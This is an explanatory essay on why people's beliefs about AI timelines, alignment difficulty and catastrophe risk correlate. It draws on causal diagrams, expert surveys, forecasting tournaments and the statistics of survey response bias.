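# Do AI risk beliefs share a common cause, or is one inferred from another? Methods and evidence

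## Why might a person's beliefs about AI risk go together?

Beliefs about AI risk are a person's views on how soon advanced artificial intelligence will arrive, how hard it will be to control, and how likely it is to end in disaster. Experts disagree about all three. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero. A person's views on these questions also tend to go together. Among the 111 AI experts Field surveyed, those who saw AI as a tool that people can switch off also tended to think that talk of catastrophe was overblown.

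Three beliefs are enough to show the problem:

- **T**: advanced AI comes soon.
- **A**: alignment is hard, where alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend.
- **C**: catastrophe is likely.

C is a bottom-line estimate, a person's probability that AI causes a catastrophe, often written p(doom). T and A are premises, narrower beliefs that bear on C. All three come in degrees, so a survey can record each as a number, with higher numbers meaning "sooner" for T, "harder" for A and "likelier" for C.

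If people who score high on one of the three beliefs usually score high on the others, they may be reasoning from T and A to C. They might instead be gloomy people who would have said yes to all three, or they might have picked up the whole set from friends. The survey results would look much the same in each case.

### Correlation, partial correlation and arrow diagrams

Two measures correlate when they tend to rise and fall together across people. The usual summary is the correlation coefficient, r, which runs from −1 to +1. To compute it, researchers express each person's two answers as distances from the average, in units of the typical spread (the standard deviation), then multiply the two distances and average the products over everyone. People who are high on both measures or low on both raise r, while people who are high on one and low on the other lower it. An r of zero means the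 measures have no straight-line relation.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed that whenever two events correlate, either one causes the other or some earlier event causes both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) gives his example of a theatre troupe whose leading lady and leading man eat at the same restaurants. On one night in ten the food is tainted, and each actor falls ill with probability 0.8. On other nights the probability is 0.1. Each actor is ill on 17% of nights, so if the illnesses were independent, both would be ill on about 2.9% of nights (0.17 × 0.17). Both are actually ill on 7.3% of nights, a correlation of 0.31, though neither infects the other. The correlation disappears when only nights with tainted food are counted, or only nights with good food. Reichenbach's term for this is that the food "screens off" one illness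 from the other.

Partial correlation puts a number on this. It is the correlation left between two measures, x and y, once what each shares with a third measure, z, is out of the way:

r(x,y given z) = [r(x,y) − r(x,z) × r(y,z)] / √[(1 − r(x,z)²) × (1 − r(y,z)²)]

Each actor's illness correlates at 0.56 with tainted food. The product of these two correlations is 0.31, which equals the correlation between the illnesses, so the partial correlation controlling for the food is zero. A researcher who wants to do the same for T and A has to guess correctly what their common cause would be and have a measure of it.

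Arrow diagrams are a way to write such guesses down. Rohrer (2018), in *Thinking Clearly About Correlations and Causation*, introduces them for psychologists. An arrow from X to Y means that changing X, with everything else held fixed, would change Y. Three patterns make up every larger diagram:

- A chain, X → Y → Z, produces a correlation between X and Z, and the correlation reflects a real effect.
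- A fork, X ← Y → Z, also produces a correlation between X and Z, although neither affects the other. Tainted food and the two actors form a fork.
- An inverted fork, X → Y ← Z, produces no correlation between X and Z. Two things can both affect a third and have nothing to do with each other.

Rohrer stresses that the arrows come from the researcher's knowledge of the subject. Correlations alone do not supply them.

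### Six accounts

The simplest account is a shared disposition, an unobserved trait or outlook D that shapes several beliefs at once (D → T, D → A, D → C). D could be an anxious temperament or a general picture of how the world works. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how 22 forecasters and experts with opposed views spent eight weeks examining their disagreement. The sceptics tended to start from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones, and they put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps. Either starting point could plausibly affect a person's answers on all of T, A and C.

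In forward inference, a person derives their estimate of catastrophe (C) from their beliefs about timelines (T) and alignment difficulty (A), as in T → C ← A. If advanced AI comes soon, researchers have little time to solve alignment, and if alignment is hard, they need a lot of time, so catastrophe is likely. Heninger (2022), in *Against a General Factor of Doom*, recommends roughly this procedure: answer the specific questions independently, combine the answers into several plausible futures, and only then estimate the probability of doom. The diagram is an inverted fork, so forward inference makes C correlate with T and with A but gives T and A no reason to correlate with each other. If they do, there must be another explanation, such as a further arrow from T to A. For instance, someone might think that AI which arrives soon will use today's methods, and that today's methods are hard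 to align.

In reverse inference, a person settles on the bottom-line estimate first and then fits the premises to it (T ← C → A). Heninger suspects that many people do this, and calls the feeling they start from a "general factor of doom". In this case T and A do correlate, because both follow from C. Reverse inference is often bad reasoning, but a person who learns that well-informed people expect a catastrophe has some reason to find the premises that would lead to one more plausible.

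Asking people for their reasons does not show which direction they reasoned in, since someone who started from C and worked backwards will still give T and A as reasons for C. *Why They Disagree* (2025) maps the arguments that proponents and critics of AI made on Lex Fridman's podcast. It makes no claim about why the speakers argue as they do, because the reasoning people express may differ from the reasoning that produced their opinion.

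The arrows can also run both ways (T ⇄ C ⇄ A). Under mutual adjustment, a person notices that two beliefs conflict and changes whichever is easier to change. The political scientist Philip Converse (1964), in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, describes a demonstration by the psychologist McGuire, who scattered the statements of a few syllogisms through a long student questionnaire without mentioning that they were related. When the students answered the questionnaire again a week later, their answers were more consistent. Just thinking about the statements within a short time seems to have been enough. Standard arrow diagrams do not allow loops, so, as Rohrer explains, a researcher has to draw such a process with time steps (T in January affects C in February, which affects T in March) and needs repeated measurements to study it.

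People may also learn the whole set from their group, G (G → T, G → A, G → C). Converse thought this was the usual case in politics. In his account, a few people work out a system of ideas, which then spreads in "packages" that everyone else comes to see as natural wholes. He distinguished knowing *what goes with what* from knowing *why*. Most Americans of his time had learned that communists are atheists, but he doubted that more than a quarter would try to explain the link. He used the Shakers, a religious sect with plain dress, communal property and a withdrawal from worldly life, to show how loose such packages can be. The Shakers loved machines and invented a forerunner of the washing machine, although a visitor who knew the Amish would expect them to shun machines.

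Social pressure can keep a set of beliefs together after people have learned it. *How Norms Shape the Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (2023) varied the order of survey questions and found that respondents kept closer to their ideology when reminders of its norms came before the policy questions.

Finally, people's answers may correlate even if their beliefs do not. A response style is a habit of answering in a certain way regardless of the question, such as agreeing with statements or choosing the ends of the scale. If R is such a habit, the arrows run from R to the answers about T, A and C, and the beliefs themselves may be unconnected. Overlapping questions can produce a similar artefact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a dart thrown at random at a board with two overlapping regions. Hitting one region is correlated with hitting the other, though neither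 hit causes the other. Likewise, anyone who gives a high probability to an AI catastrophe before 2100 has already partly answered the question of when advanced AI will arrive.

The correlations among T, A and C cannot show whether their common cause is a disposition, a group or a response style, because all three produce forks. To tell them apart, a researcher has to measure the candidate cause itself.

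These accounts can also combine. Someone might take T from colleagues, work out A alone and infer C from the two. Coppock and Green (2022) note in *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?* that different causal models may hold for different individuals. A correlation across a population can even describe very few of the people in it. In an interview with Grossmann, in *How we connect our political beliefs*, Mark Brandt of Michigan State University argues that the beliefs that go together in a society do not necessarily match the connections people see between their own beliefs. For example, support for abortion rights tends to go with opposition to the death penalty, but a given person may or may not link the two.

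### Static and dynamic constraint

Converse used "constraint" for whatever binds beliefs into a system, and he defined two kinds. Static constraint is how well one belief predicts another across people at one moment. For example, an American who opposes expanding Social Security usually also opposes steeply progressive income taxes. Dynamic constraint is whether a change in one of a person's beliefs changes a related belief.

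All six accounts predict static constraint, at least in people's answers, so finding it does little to show which account is right. But a person who infers C from T should also revise C on giving up T. In their pure forms, the accounts make the following different predictions about what happens when something from outside changes a single belief.

| Account | Only T changes | Only C changes |
|---|---|---|
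| Shared disposition | A and C stay | T and A stay |
| Forward inference | C moves, A stays | T and A stay |
| Reverse inference | A and C stay | T and A move |
| Mutual adjustment | C moves, then A | T and A move |
| Learning from a group | A and C stay, unless the person also changes group | T and A stay, with the same exception |
| Response style | A and C stay | T and A stay |

It is hard to change only one belief at a time. Coppock and Green, who ran persuasion experiments on political beliefs, point out that the initial change must be large enough to trace and must come from a cause that directly affects only one belief. Real events seldom meet these conditions. The release of a surprisingly capable AI model might shorten a person's timelines and also directly increase their fear of catastrophe, so both beliefs would change without the person inferring one from the other. A persuasive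 essay about timelines can do the same if it dwells on the dangers. Coppock and Green therefore treat a change in the second belief as inconclusive. They learn more when a message changes the belief it targets but a related belief stays the same, because this suggests that the change did not spread through a shared belief system. Even this inference depends on how much the first belief matters to the second. Someone who thinks timelines make only a slight difference to the risk of catastrophe will show almost no change in their beliefs about that risk, however carefully they reason.

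### What hangs on the answer

The term "crux" comes from the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that teaches reasoning workshops. CFAR calls one belief a crux of another if learning that the first was false would be enough to make a person drop the second. For example, if a supporter of school uniforms would give up the idea on learning that uniforms do nothing to soften class distinctions, then the belief that uniforms soften those distinctions is a crux. People debating AI risk use the word more loosely, because few of them hold an overall estimate that any single fact could overturn. They use it for a question whose answer, if it changed, would change a person's view of the overall risk from AI.

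Beliefs about timelines or alignment are cruxes in this sense only to the extent that people infer their estimates of catastrophe from them. If people do, good evidence on timelines or alignment should change those estimates, and research on these questions is a way to reduce the disagreement. If a temperament or a community produces all three beliefs, evidence on timelines may change beliefs about timelines without changing estimates of catastrophe. In the Forecasting Research Institute's project, the concerned group's median estimate of existential catastrophe by 2100 went from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' went from 0.10% to 0.12%. That is very little movement for so much discussion, but it does not prove a shared disposition, because people who infer strictly from their premises will also keep their estimates if nobody changes their minds about the premises.

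The answer also affects how much weight a set of agreeing beliefs deserves. If a person's pessimistic answers to ten separate questions all express one outlook, they rest on one judgement and don't provide ten separate reasons for worry. When ten judgements have errors of equal size and any two of those errors correlate at r, averaging the ten removes only as much random error as averaging 10 / (1 + 9r) independent judgements would. At r = 0.5, that is about 1.8 judgements. The same applies to ten optimistic answers, and to ten people who learned their views in the same place.

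Some beliefs about AI ought to depend on each other, so correlation between them is not in itself a sign of irrationality. A careful reasoner should expect the correlations to have some structure, though people will disagree about what it is. Heninger gives the example of the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who seems to think that short timelines go with a *slower* takeoff, meaning a more gradual rise in AI capabilities. Many others would pair short timelines with a fast takeoff, since both sound alarming. Heninger would find it suspicious only if every alarming answer went with every other, across questions as different as how fragile human values are and how hard AI governance is to enforce.

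A shared disposition can produce accurate beliefs. Someone with a sound general sense of how fast technology changes will tend to be right about several questions without inferring one answer from another. Correct reasoning from T and A to C, on the other hand, will still lead to a wrong answer about C if alignment turns out to be easy.

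## How strongly do AI risk beliefs go together among researchers?

Heninger, writing for the research group AI Impacts, proposed a "general factor of doom" to explain a puzzling survey result about climate change. In a 2019 survey by Dannenberg and Zitzelsberger, climate experts who expected severe damage and had little confidence in current efforts to prevent it were more opposed to geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet) than less pessimistic experts were. Heninger had expected the opposite, since severe damage and weak prevention are both reasons to consider other options. He guessed that each expert had an overall sense of how badly climate change would turn out, and that their answers about damage, mitigation and geoengineering mostly reflected it.

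When Heninger posted the essay on the forum LessWrong, readers offered other explanations. Experts who want to cut emissions may see geoengineering as a rival to the policy they prefer. Some may even oppose it because they think it would work and so relieve governments of the pressure to cut emissions. One reader also noted that in the same survey, experts were more favourable to geoengineering if they expected severe damage in their own country, which a single sense of doom does not easily explain.

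### A test with unrelated questions

Heninger proposed asking people questions that are all relevant to doom but have no obvious connection to each other. For climate change, his examples include how much 1°C of warming would weaken the Asian monsoon and how much carbon dioxide the United States will emit in 2040. The monsoon question specifies the amount of warming, so a forecast of American emissions doesn't help answer it. If the two answers correlate anyway, people probably did not infer one from the other.

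He then listed nine questions about AI, several of them about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or exceeds people at most kinds of intellectual work.

1. How soon will someone develop AGI?
2. How abrupt will the takeoff be after that?
3. How fragile are good values, or is a similar ethical system about as good?
4. How hard is it to teach an AI a value system?
5. How hard is it to make an AGI corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction from people?
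6. Will simple alignment failures come before catastrophic ones?
7. How likely is human extinction if nobody solves alignment?
8. How hard is it to design good governance for research on AI capabilities?
9. How hard is it to put that governance into practice and enforce it?

Heninger had only a "vague impression" that people's answers to these correlate. He did have some data to hand, from AI Impacts' 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, and he checked three pairs of questions in it:

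- the year by which a respondent gave human-level AI an even chance, and the probability that technological progress would be ten times faster two years after it arrived
- the probability of human-level AI within 20 years, and the probability that AI vastly smarter than humans would follow within two years of it
- the probability of human-level AI within 10 years, and the probability that humans go extinct because they lose control of it

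None of the pairs looked correlated. Heninger did not know whether this meant that the researchers were using several detailed models or that they "don't even have a simple model". He also thought the survey was probably the wrong place to look, because he was interested in AI safety researchers and few respondents worked on safety.

The lack of a visible correlation in the third pair is a problem for the inference explanation as well as for the general factor. If machine learning researchers inferred their estimates of extinction from their timelines, the two answers should correlate. Careless answers might be hiding a real correlation, though. If half of the variation in each answer is random, a correlation of 0.5 between two beliefs shrinks to 0.25 between the answers, which is hard to see by eye. All three pairs also involve timelines, so they don't show whether beliefs about alignment,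 values and governance go together.

A positive result would not show which common cause was responsible. The test is mainly useful for ruling out that respondents inferred one answer from the other, and it can do that only if the questions are unrelated.

### Which of these beliefs ought to correlate?

Much of the LessWrong discussion was about that condition. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that timelines, takeoff speed and p(doom) should be heavily correlated, because short timelines and a fast takeoff both leave the world less time to prepare, react and correct mistakes. He was surprised that people's views on them were not more correlated. He also disagreed with the view, which Heninger attributed to Paul Christiano, that short timelines go with a slower takeoff. Kokotajlo accepted that a slow takeoff brings AGI forward, because the early systems speed up research. But he thought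 a stronger effect runs the other way, because an AGI that requires more training arrives later and the world approaches it more gradually.

Another commenter, Richard Korzekwa, tried to work out how much of the cluster a single argument could explain. Suppose someone thinks that current research will by default fall into AGI with little warning. That view makes short timelines, a fast takeoff, hard alignment and poor coordination all more plausible. Korzekwa did not see why it should also lead to four other beliefs that the same people often hold:

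- Warning shots (smaller disasters that reveal the danger) will not improve anyone's behaviour at all.
- Someone will pour resources into AGI even against serious efforts to prevent it.
- Narrow AI, built for particular tasks, has basically no strategic importance.
- The cost of computing will go on falling at about the present rate.

Kokotajlo agreed that these four should be only mildly correlated with views on timelines and takeoff, and that somebody should measure the correlations. This improves on Heninger's test because someone on the other side of the argument has agreed in advance which correlations would be suspicious. Even so, Korzekwa thought of a general view that would partly connect the second set, namely that it is hard to align anything, whether AI systems, institutions or civilisations.

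The commenter leogao answered all nine of Heninger's questions and said most of the answers came from one underlying model. They were mostly pessimistic: short timelines, a fast takeoff, hard corrigibility, and a probability of extinction above 90% if alignment goes unsolved. But leogao did not expect it to be hard to teach an AGI values, and thought good governance was relatively easy to design, leaving aside the difficulty of enforcing it. Someone answering purely from a feeling of doom would have had no reason to make those exceptions. However, these are one person's answers, and leogao wrote them in reply to a post about that bias.

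### Field's survey of 111 experts

Field's survey comes closer to measuring these correlations. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, and put the response rate at about 10%. He also wrote to about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers at the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship, where he was a fellow. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship.

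Field used the language model Claude to extract the main objections to AI safety from 42 interviews that Vael Gates had conducted with AI experts, then turned the nine most common objections into statements. Respondents rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field defined AGI for them as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The table shortens the statements and gives the share of all respondents who agreed with each one, the average rating in each profession, and the standard deviation of ratings across the whole sample.

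| Statement | Agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 | 1.31 |
| 2. Some AIs may have welfare that matters | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 | 1.17 |
| 3. Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 | 1.18 |
| 4. Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 | 1.07 |
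| 5. Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 | 1.19 |
| 6. We can always turn AIs off | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 | 1.32 |
| 7. Drives for self-preservation will emerge | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 | 1.03 |
| 8. Safety work slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 | 1.18 |
| 9. Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 | 1.13 |

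Field found two clusters of beliefs. Respondents who agreed with one of statements 4, 5 and 6 tended to agree with the others (the "AI as controllable tool" cluster), and the same was true of statements 7 and 9 (the "AI as uncontrollable agent" cluster). His network diagram of the clusters covers the five statements with the strongest correlations, plus a question about when people should build AGI. A line connects two items only if their correlation is at least 0.25 and statistically significant.

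A correlation of 0.25 is modest, meaning that one answer accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other. With 111 respondents it is also imprecise, and is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.07 to 0.42. Chance would produce fewer than one correlation of that size on average among the 45 possible pairs of items, so it is not a good explanation for the whole pattern. But a diagram of the strongest links leaves out the weak ones, which a critic of the general factor would want to see. Field does mention one weak link: the belief that AIs may have welfare that matters correlated minimally with the other beliefs, although one might expect people who see AI as an agent to accept it more readily.

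The clusters are groups of statements, so they do not show that the experts fall into two camps. A continuous range of views from relaxed to worried would produce the same correlations. Many experts also combined views from both clusters. If 43% think catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% think technical researchers should be concerned about them, at least 20% must think both. These views are compatible, because someone can think public debate exaggerates the risks and still want engineers to take them seriously.

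The survey has some gaps as evidence of how T, A and C relate. Field asked when people *should* build AGI, which is a preference, and those who think AI is dangerous unsurprisingly want it later. Statement 1 is the closest to a timeline forecast, but it combines a claim about how far away AGI is with a claim about whether to worry. Field did not ask for a probability of catastrophe. All nine statements also came from one debate, so they are close to the opposite of the unrelated questions that Heninger wanted.

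Field also asked how well respondents knew certain terms from AI safety. Only 21% knew "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. The term refers to the tendency of agents with different final goals to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Familiarity with it correlated at −0.23 with the view that catastrophic risks are overstated. Among people familiar with "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always turn AIs off, against 41% of the rest. (Since 23% of the sample knew the term, that 15% is only about four people.)

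Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. If so, exposure to the literature would be a common cause of several beliefs. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety, and people who work on it learn the vocabulary as part of the job.

### How mixing communities produces a correlation

Safety researchers differ from everyone else on several of Field's statements, and this alone makes the statements correlate across the whole sample. For example, safety researchers average 1.57 on "catastrophic risks are overstated", compared with 3.27 for academics, and 1.29 on "we can always turn AIs off", compared with 2.93 for academics.

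Now suppose that within each profession the two answers are completely unrelated. In the combined sample, someone who strongly rejects the first statement is still more likely than average to be a safety researcher, and so more likely to reject the second. The size of the resulting correlation depends on the two gaps and on the share of each group. Safety researchers make up 9.3% of the sample. If everyone else has the academics' averages, the calculation is:

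r = (0.093 × 0.907 × 1.70 × 1.64) / (1.19 × 1.32) ≈ 0.15

The first two numbers are the shares of the two groups, and the denominator contains the standard deviations of the two statements. The pooled data therefore show a correlation of 0.15 although the statements are uncorrelated within each group. The pooled correlation could be positive even if the correlation within each group were negative.

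This effect is too small to account for Field's network, where lines start at a correlation of 0.25. It contributes less for other pairs. For statements 4 and 5 it adds about 0.06, because the professions differ less over whether future AIs will be tools. Removing the effect can still weaken a link considerably. If the pooled correlation between statements 5 and 6 were exactly 0.25, the correlation within the professions would be about 0.12.

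The effect also depends heavily on whom a researcher invites. If safety researchers were half of the sample, with the same averages and spread within each profession, pooling alone would produce a correlation of about 0.34, which is large enough to appear as a line in the diagram. Two surveys with different mixes of experts could therefore report quite different correlations even if no expert's beliefs changed. All of these figures are rough because they rest on very few safety researchers. Each of that group's nine averages is a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven people answered.

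A correlation that comes from pooling communities still describes the field as a whole. It is equally consistent with people learning a set of beliefs from their group and with people choosing their profession because of what they already believed. Correlations within a single community are a better starting point for finding out whether one belief leads to another in a person's own thinking. The academics in Field's sample, about two thirds of the total, are the obvious choice, though communities within academia could cause the same problem on a smaller scale.

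### The reading trial

Field also ran a small experiment. After rating the nine statements, each respondent read one of four texts, chosen at random, and then rated the statements again. The texts were:

- a summary of the alignment problem by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher and textbook author
- Bill Joy's essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", which is mainly about other technologies
- a passage from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a vivid scenario of the near future
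- a WIRED article on the malicious use of AI, which does not mention AGI or existential risk and served as the baseline

Respondents rated Russell's text the most favourably. After reading, they agreed slightly less that catastrophic risks are overstated and slightly more that researchers should be concerned, but the data were too weak to show that the texts had any effect. Field takes the lack of a clear change as support for "robust, coherent and distinct worldviews".

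The trial was too small to support that reading. Only 87 people continued past the texts, or about 22 per text. Ratings of statement 5 have a standard deviation of 1.19, so the difference between two groups of 22 has a standard error of 1.19 × √(2/22), or about 0.36 points. The true difference would have to be about 2.8 standard errors, or about one point on a five-point scale, to give an 80% chance of a significant result.

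Comparing each person's second rating with their first helps because it removes differences between people that existed before the reading. If the two ratings correlate at 0.8, the required difference falls to about 0.64 points. The groups would differ by that much if, for example, nearly two thirds of the people who read Russell moved one step towards concern and nobody in the baseline group moved. A few minutes' reading would rarely change experts' ratings that much, whatever the structure of their beliefs. Because no belief clearly changed, the trial cannot show whether a change in one belief spreads to the others.

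### Evidence from other surveys

Heninger also wondered whether people who are gloomy about one field are gloomy about others. This tended to be true in a forecasting tournament held from June to October 2022. The participants, who were not all AI researchers, were experts on existential risks and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that estimates of risk were highly correlated across topics, so participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for biological risks and nuclear weapons.

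This is the best evidence so far for something like a general factor, since a person's view on alignment has little bearing on the chance of nuclear war. It is not decisive, because some participants may have reasoned that advanced AI makes engineered pandemics or wars more likely. Pooling experts with superforecasters also pushes the correlations up, since the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6% and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. The two groups also differed in their ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people give priority to preventing extinction. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

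The cluster also seems to have limits. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that the participants most worried about AI gave particularly extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. General pessimism should have affected both. Karger and colleagues favour the explanation that people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when they don't expect a result to embarrass them soon. A simpler possibility is that there is more evidence on near-term questions, so a forecaster's outlook matters less.

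Clearer Thinking, an organisation that runs psychological studies, asked what appears to be a sample of the general public about 16 concerns over AI, including job losses and plagiarism. A factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying dimensions behind many answers, produced one strongly dominant factor, meaning that people who worried about one thing tended to worry about the rest. But worrying about many harms is different from holding a set of beliefs about timelines and alignment, and the public may have thought much less than researchers about how the issues connect.

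Larger surveys of experts do not necessarily show whether concerns go together. For the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, a team asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries an open question about what worried them most. The answers help show which concerns come to mind first, but a researcher who is equally afraid of job losses and extinction may mention only one of them.

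The Forecasting Research Institute now has more suitable data from a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public that it surveys repeatedly. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes one wave, on when AGI will arrive. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the next, on the probability that AI directly causes a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population. The institute could match the answers of people who took part in both waves and calculate the correlation between T and C separately for experts and superforecasters.

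AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* covers alignment researchers, the group Heninger most wanted to ask, and comes with a public tool for filtering the data and running regressions. Other researchers can use the tool to look for correlations within that community, as far as the survey's questions allow.

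## How much of the correlation comes from the way people answer surveys?

Any correlation in surveys like these reflects how people answer questions as well as what they believe. Respondents usually answer all the questions in one sitting, in one mood and on one kind of scale, and each has their own way of using that scale. Researchers call the variation that answers share for these reasons *common method variance*.

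### Agreeing and choosing extremes

Take two statements that respondents rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree): "Advanced AI will come soon" and "Alignment is hard". Suppose that the two beliefs are unrelated, but that some people tend to agree with whatever they read, and that this habit supplies 20% of the variance in each rating. (Variance is the square of the standard deviation.) In standard units, each rating is then

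rating = √0.20 × habit + √0.80 × everything else

The two ratings have only the habit in common, because everything else that affects them differs between the statements and is unrelated. They therefore correlate at √0.20 × √0.20 = 0.20.

If the second statement is instead "Alignment is easy", people with the habit agree with that too. Before computing the correlation, the researcher flips the scores for this statement, so that 5 becomes 1 and a high number again means "hard". The habit now raises the score for T and lowers the score for A, and the correlation is −0.20.

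Researchers can detect a habit of agreeing with survey statements by wording some statements about each belief in one direction and some in the other. If a real link between two beliefs contributes 0.30 to their correlation and the habit contributes 0.20, statements worded in the same direction correlate at 0.50, and statements worded in opposite directions correlate at 0.10 after reverse scoring. The average (0.30) is the real link, and half the difference (0.20) is the effect of the habit. Field's nine statements include both reassuring and alarming claims, but the reassuring ones form one of his two clusters and the alarming ones form the other, so a habit of agreeing may have strengthened the links within each cluster.

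Balanced wording has its own problems. *Common Method Bias* (Podsakoff, Podsakoff and colleagues, 2024) reviews evidence that negatively worded statements often form a cluster of their own, perhaps because people settle into a pattern and stop noticing the direction of the wording. Weijters and colleagues (2009) found that placement also matters. A statement and a reversed statement on the same subject correlated at −0.26 when they were at least six places apart, but at only −0.06 when next to each other.

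A habit of choosing the ends of the scale is harder to detect. Suppose everyone leans towards worry on both questions, but half the respondents mark 4 on both and the other half mark 5. The two ratings correlate perfectly, although everyone may hold the same views. Reversing the wording does not remove this correlation, because the same respondents then mark 2 and 1, which become 4 and 5 again when the researcher flips the scores. If opinion on both questions is evenly split, the habit creates no correlation on average, because it exaggerates answers in both directions.

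### Wanting to be consistent or to fit in

Some respondents try to keep their later answers consistent with their earlier ones. Someone who has just predicted AGI within three years may feel it would look odd to then give a very low probability of catastrophe. Podsakoff and colleagues also describe "implicit theories", respondents' own assumptions about what goes with what. Someone who has never thought about alignment but knows that people with short timelines usually call it hard can give coherent answers without holding the beliefs.

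Wanting to give respectable answers can have the same effect. The respectable answer may be worry at an AI safety fellowship and scepticism in some university departments. People who care a lot about fitting in will then give the local answer to every question. Anonymity reduces the pressure, although Podsakoff and colleagues cite evidence that it can also make people answer less accurately.

The surrounding questions affect correlations too. Weijters and colleagues found a small effect, with statements on unrelated subjects correlating at 0.04 when six places apart and 0.09 when adjacent. Harrison and colleagues (1996) found a much larger effect. Ratings of an outcome's favourability and fairness correlated at 0.10 when placed among positively worded questions and at 0.50 when placed among negatively worded ones. A survey that places its timelines question among questions about extinction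 might similarly strengthen the correlation between T and C.

### How large is common method variance?

Researchers can estimate how much the survey method contributes to a correlation by measuring several traits, each by several methods, and checking how much the answers depend on the method. Podsakoff and colleagues averaged seven analyses of such data, mostly from research on business, jobs and health care. The trait accounted for 41% of the variance in answers, the method for 24%, and random error for 33%.

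Random error weakens correlations, as it may have done in the survey Heninger checked, so it works against a shared habit. If two answers share all of their method variance, the averages above imply that

observed correlation = 0.41 × true correlation + 0.24

| True correlation between the beliefs | Correlation between the answers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24 |
| 0.2 | 0.32 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 |
| 0.8 | 0.57 |

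A survey of this kind overstates weak correlations, understates strong ones, and gets a correlation of about 0.4 right by accident.

This offsetting is one reason some researchers think the problem is exaggerated. Bozionelos and Simmering (2022), in *Methodological Threat or Myth?*, distinguish common method variance from common method *bias*, which occurs only when the shared variance is large enough to lead to a wrong conclusion. They cite a simulation by Fuller and colleagues in which, with typical questionnaires, correlations were inflated only when the method accounted for more than 60% of the variance. They also reviewed 1,710 studies from six journals that publish human resource management research, and found that authors who tested for serious distortion rarely detected it.

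Podsakoff and colleagues think the usual tests for bias from the survey method are too weak to detect much. In the most popular, Harman's single-factor test, a researcher runs a factor analysis on all the answers and concludes that there is no problem unless one factor explains more than half of the variance. A method that supplied 24% of the variance in every answer would normally go undetected.

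For beliefs about AI, the answer depends on which correlation a researcher wants to explain. A shared answering habit can raise a correlation, and random error can offset this only if there is a true correlation for it to weaken. Heninger's test looks for correlations between questions that should be unrelated, so the habit has its full effect there. The figure of 0.24 may still be too high for a typical pair of questions. *A New Perspective on Method Variance* (Spector, Rosen and colleagues, 2019) argues that method variance has several sources that affect each measure differently, so two answers may share only part of it.

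### Very small probabilities

People who give probabilities cannot simply agree with everything, but they have other answering habits. Some write 50% when they mean they have no idea. When people consider something very unlikely, some write 1% and others write 0.001%. Someone who uses tiny numbers for every disaster will look consistently optimistic, even if they feel no more optimistic than someone who writes 1%.

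The resulting correlation can be large. Forecasts of rare events are easiest to compare by powers of ten, so that 1% and 0.1% are one step apart. Suppose that people's beliefs about two unrelated disasters each have a standard deviation of half a step (roughly a factor of three), and that their general tendency to give higher or lower numbers for rare events has a standard deviation of one step. The two forecasts then have a correlation of 1² / (1² + 0.5²) = 0.80. Correlating the percentages themselves removes almost all of this effect, because 1% and 0.001% are both close to zero, but the result then depends mostly on the few people who give high estimates.

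Survey estimates of extinction risk can be very unstable. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates alongside its 2022 tournament, and their median probability by 2100 was 5% for human extinction and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up, the institute showed people from the same sample ten examples of known probabilities, including 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for dying from lightning in one's lifetime, and 1 in 10 million for a random newborn becoming US president. It then asked them to fill in X in "a 1-in-X chance". The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI, which are 750,000 and 600,000 times lower.

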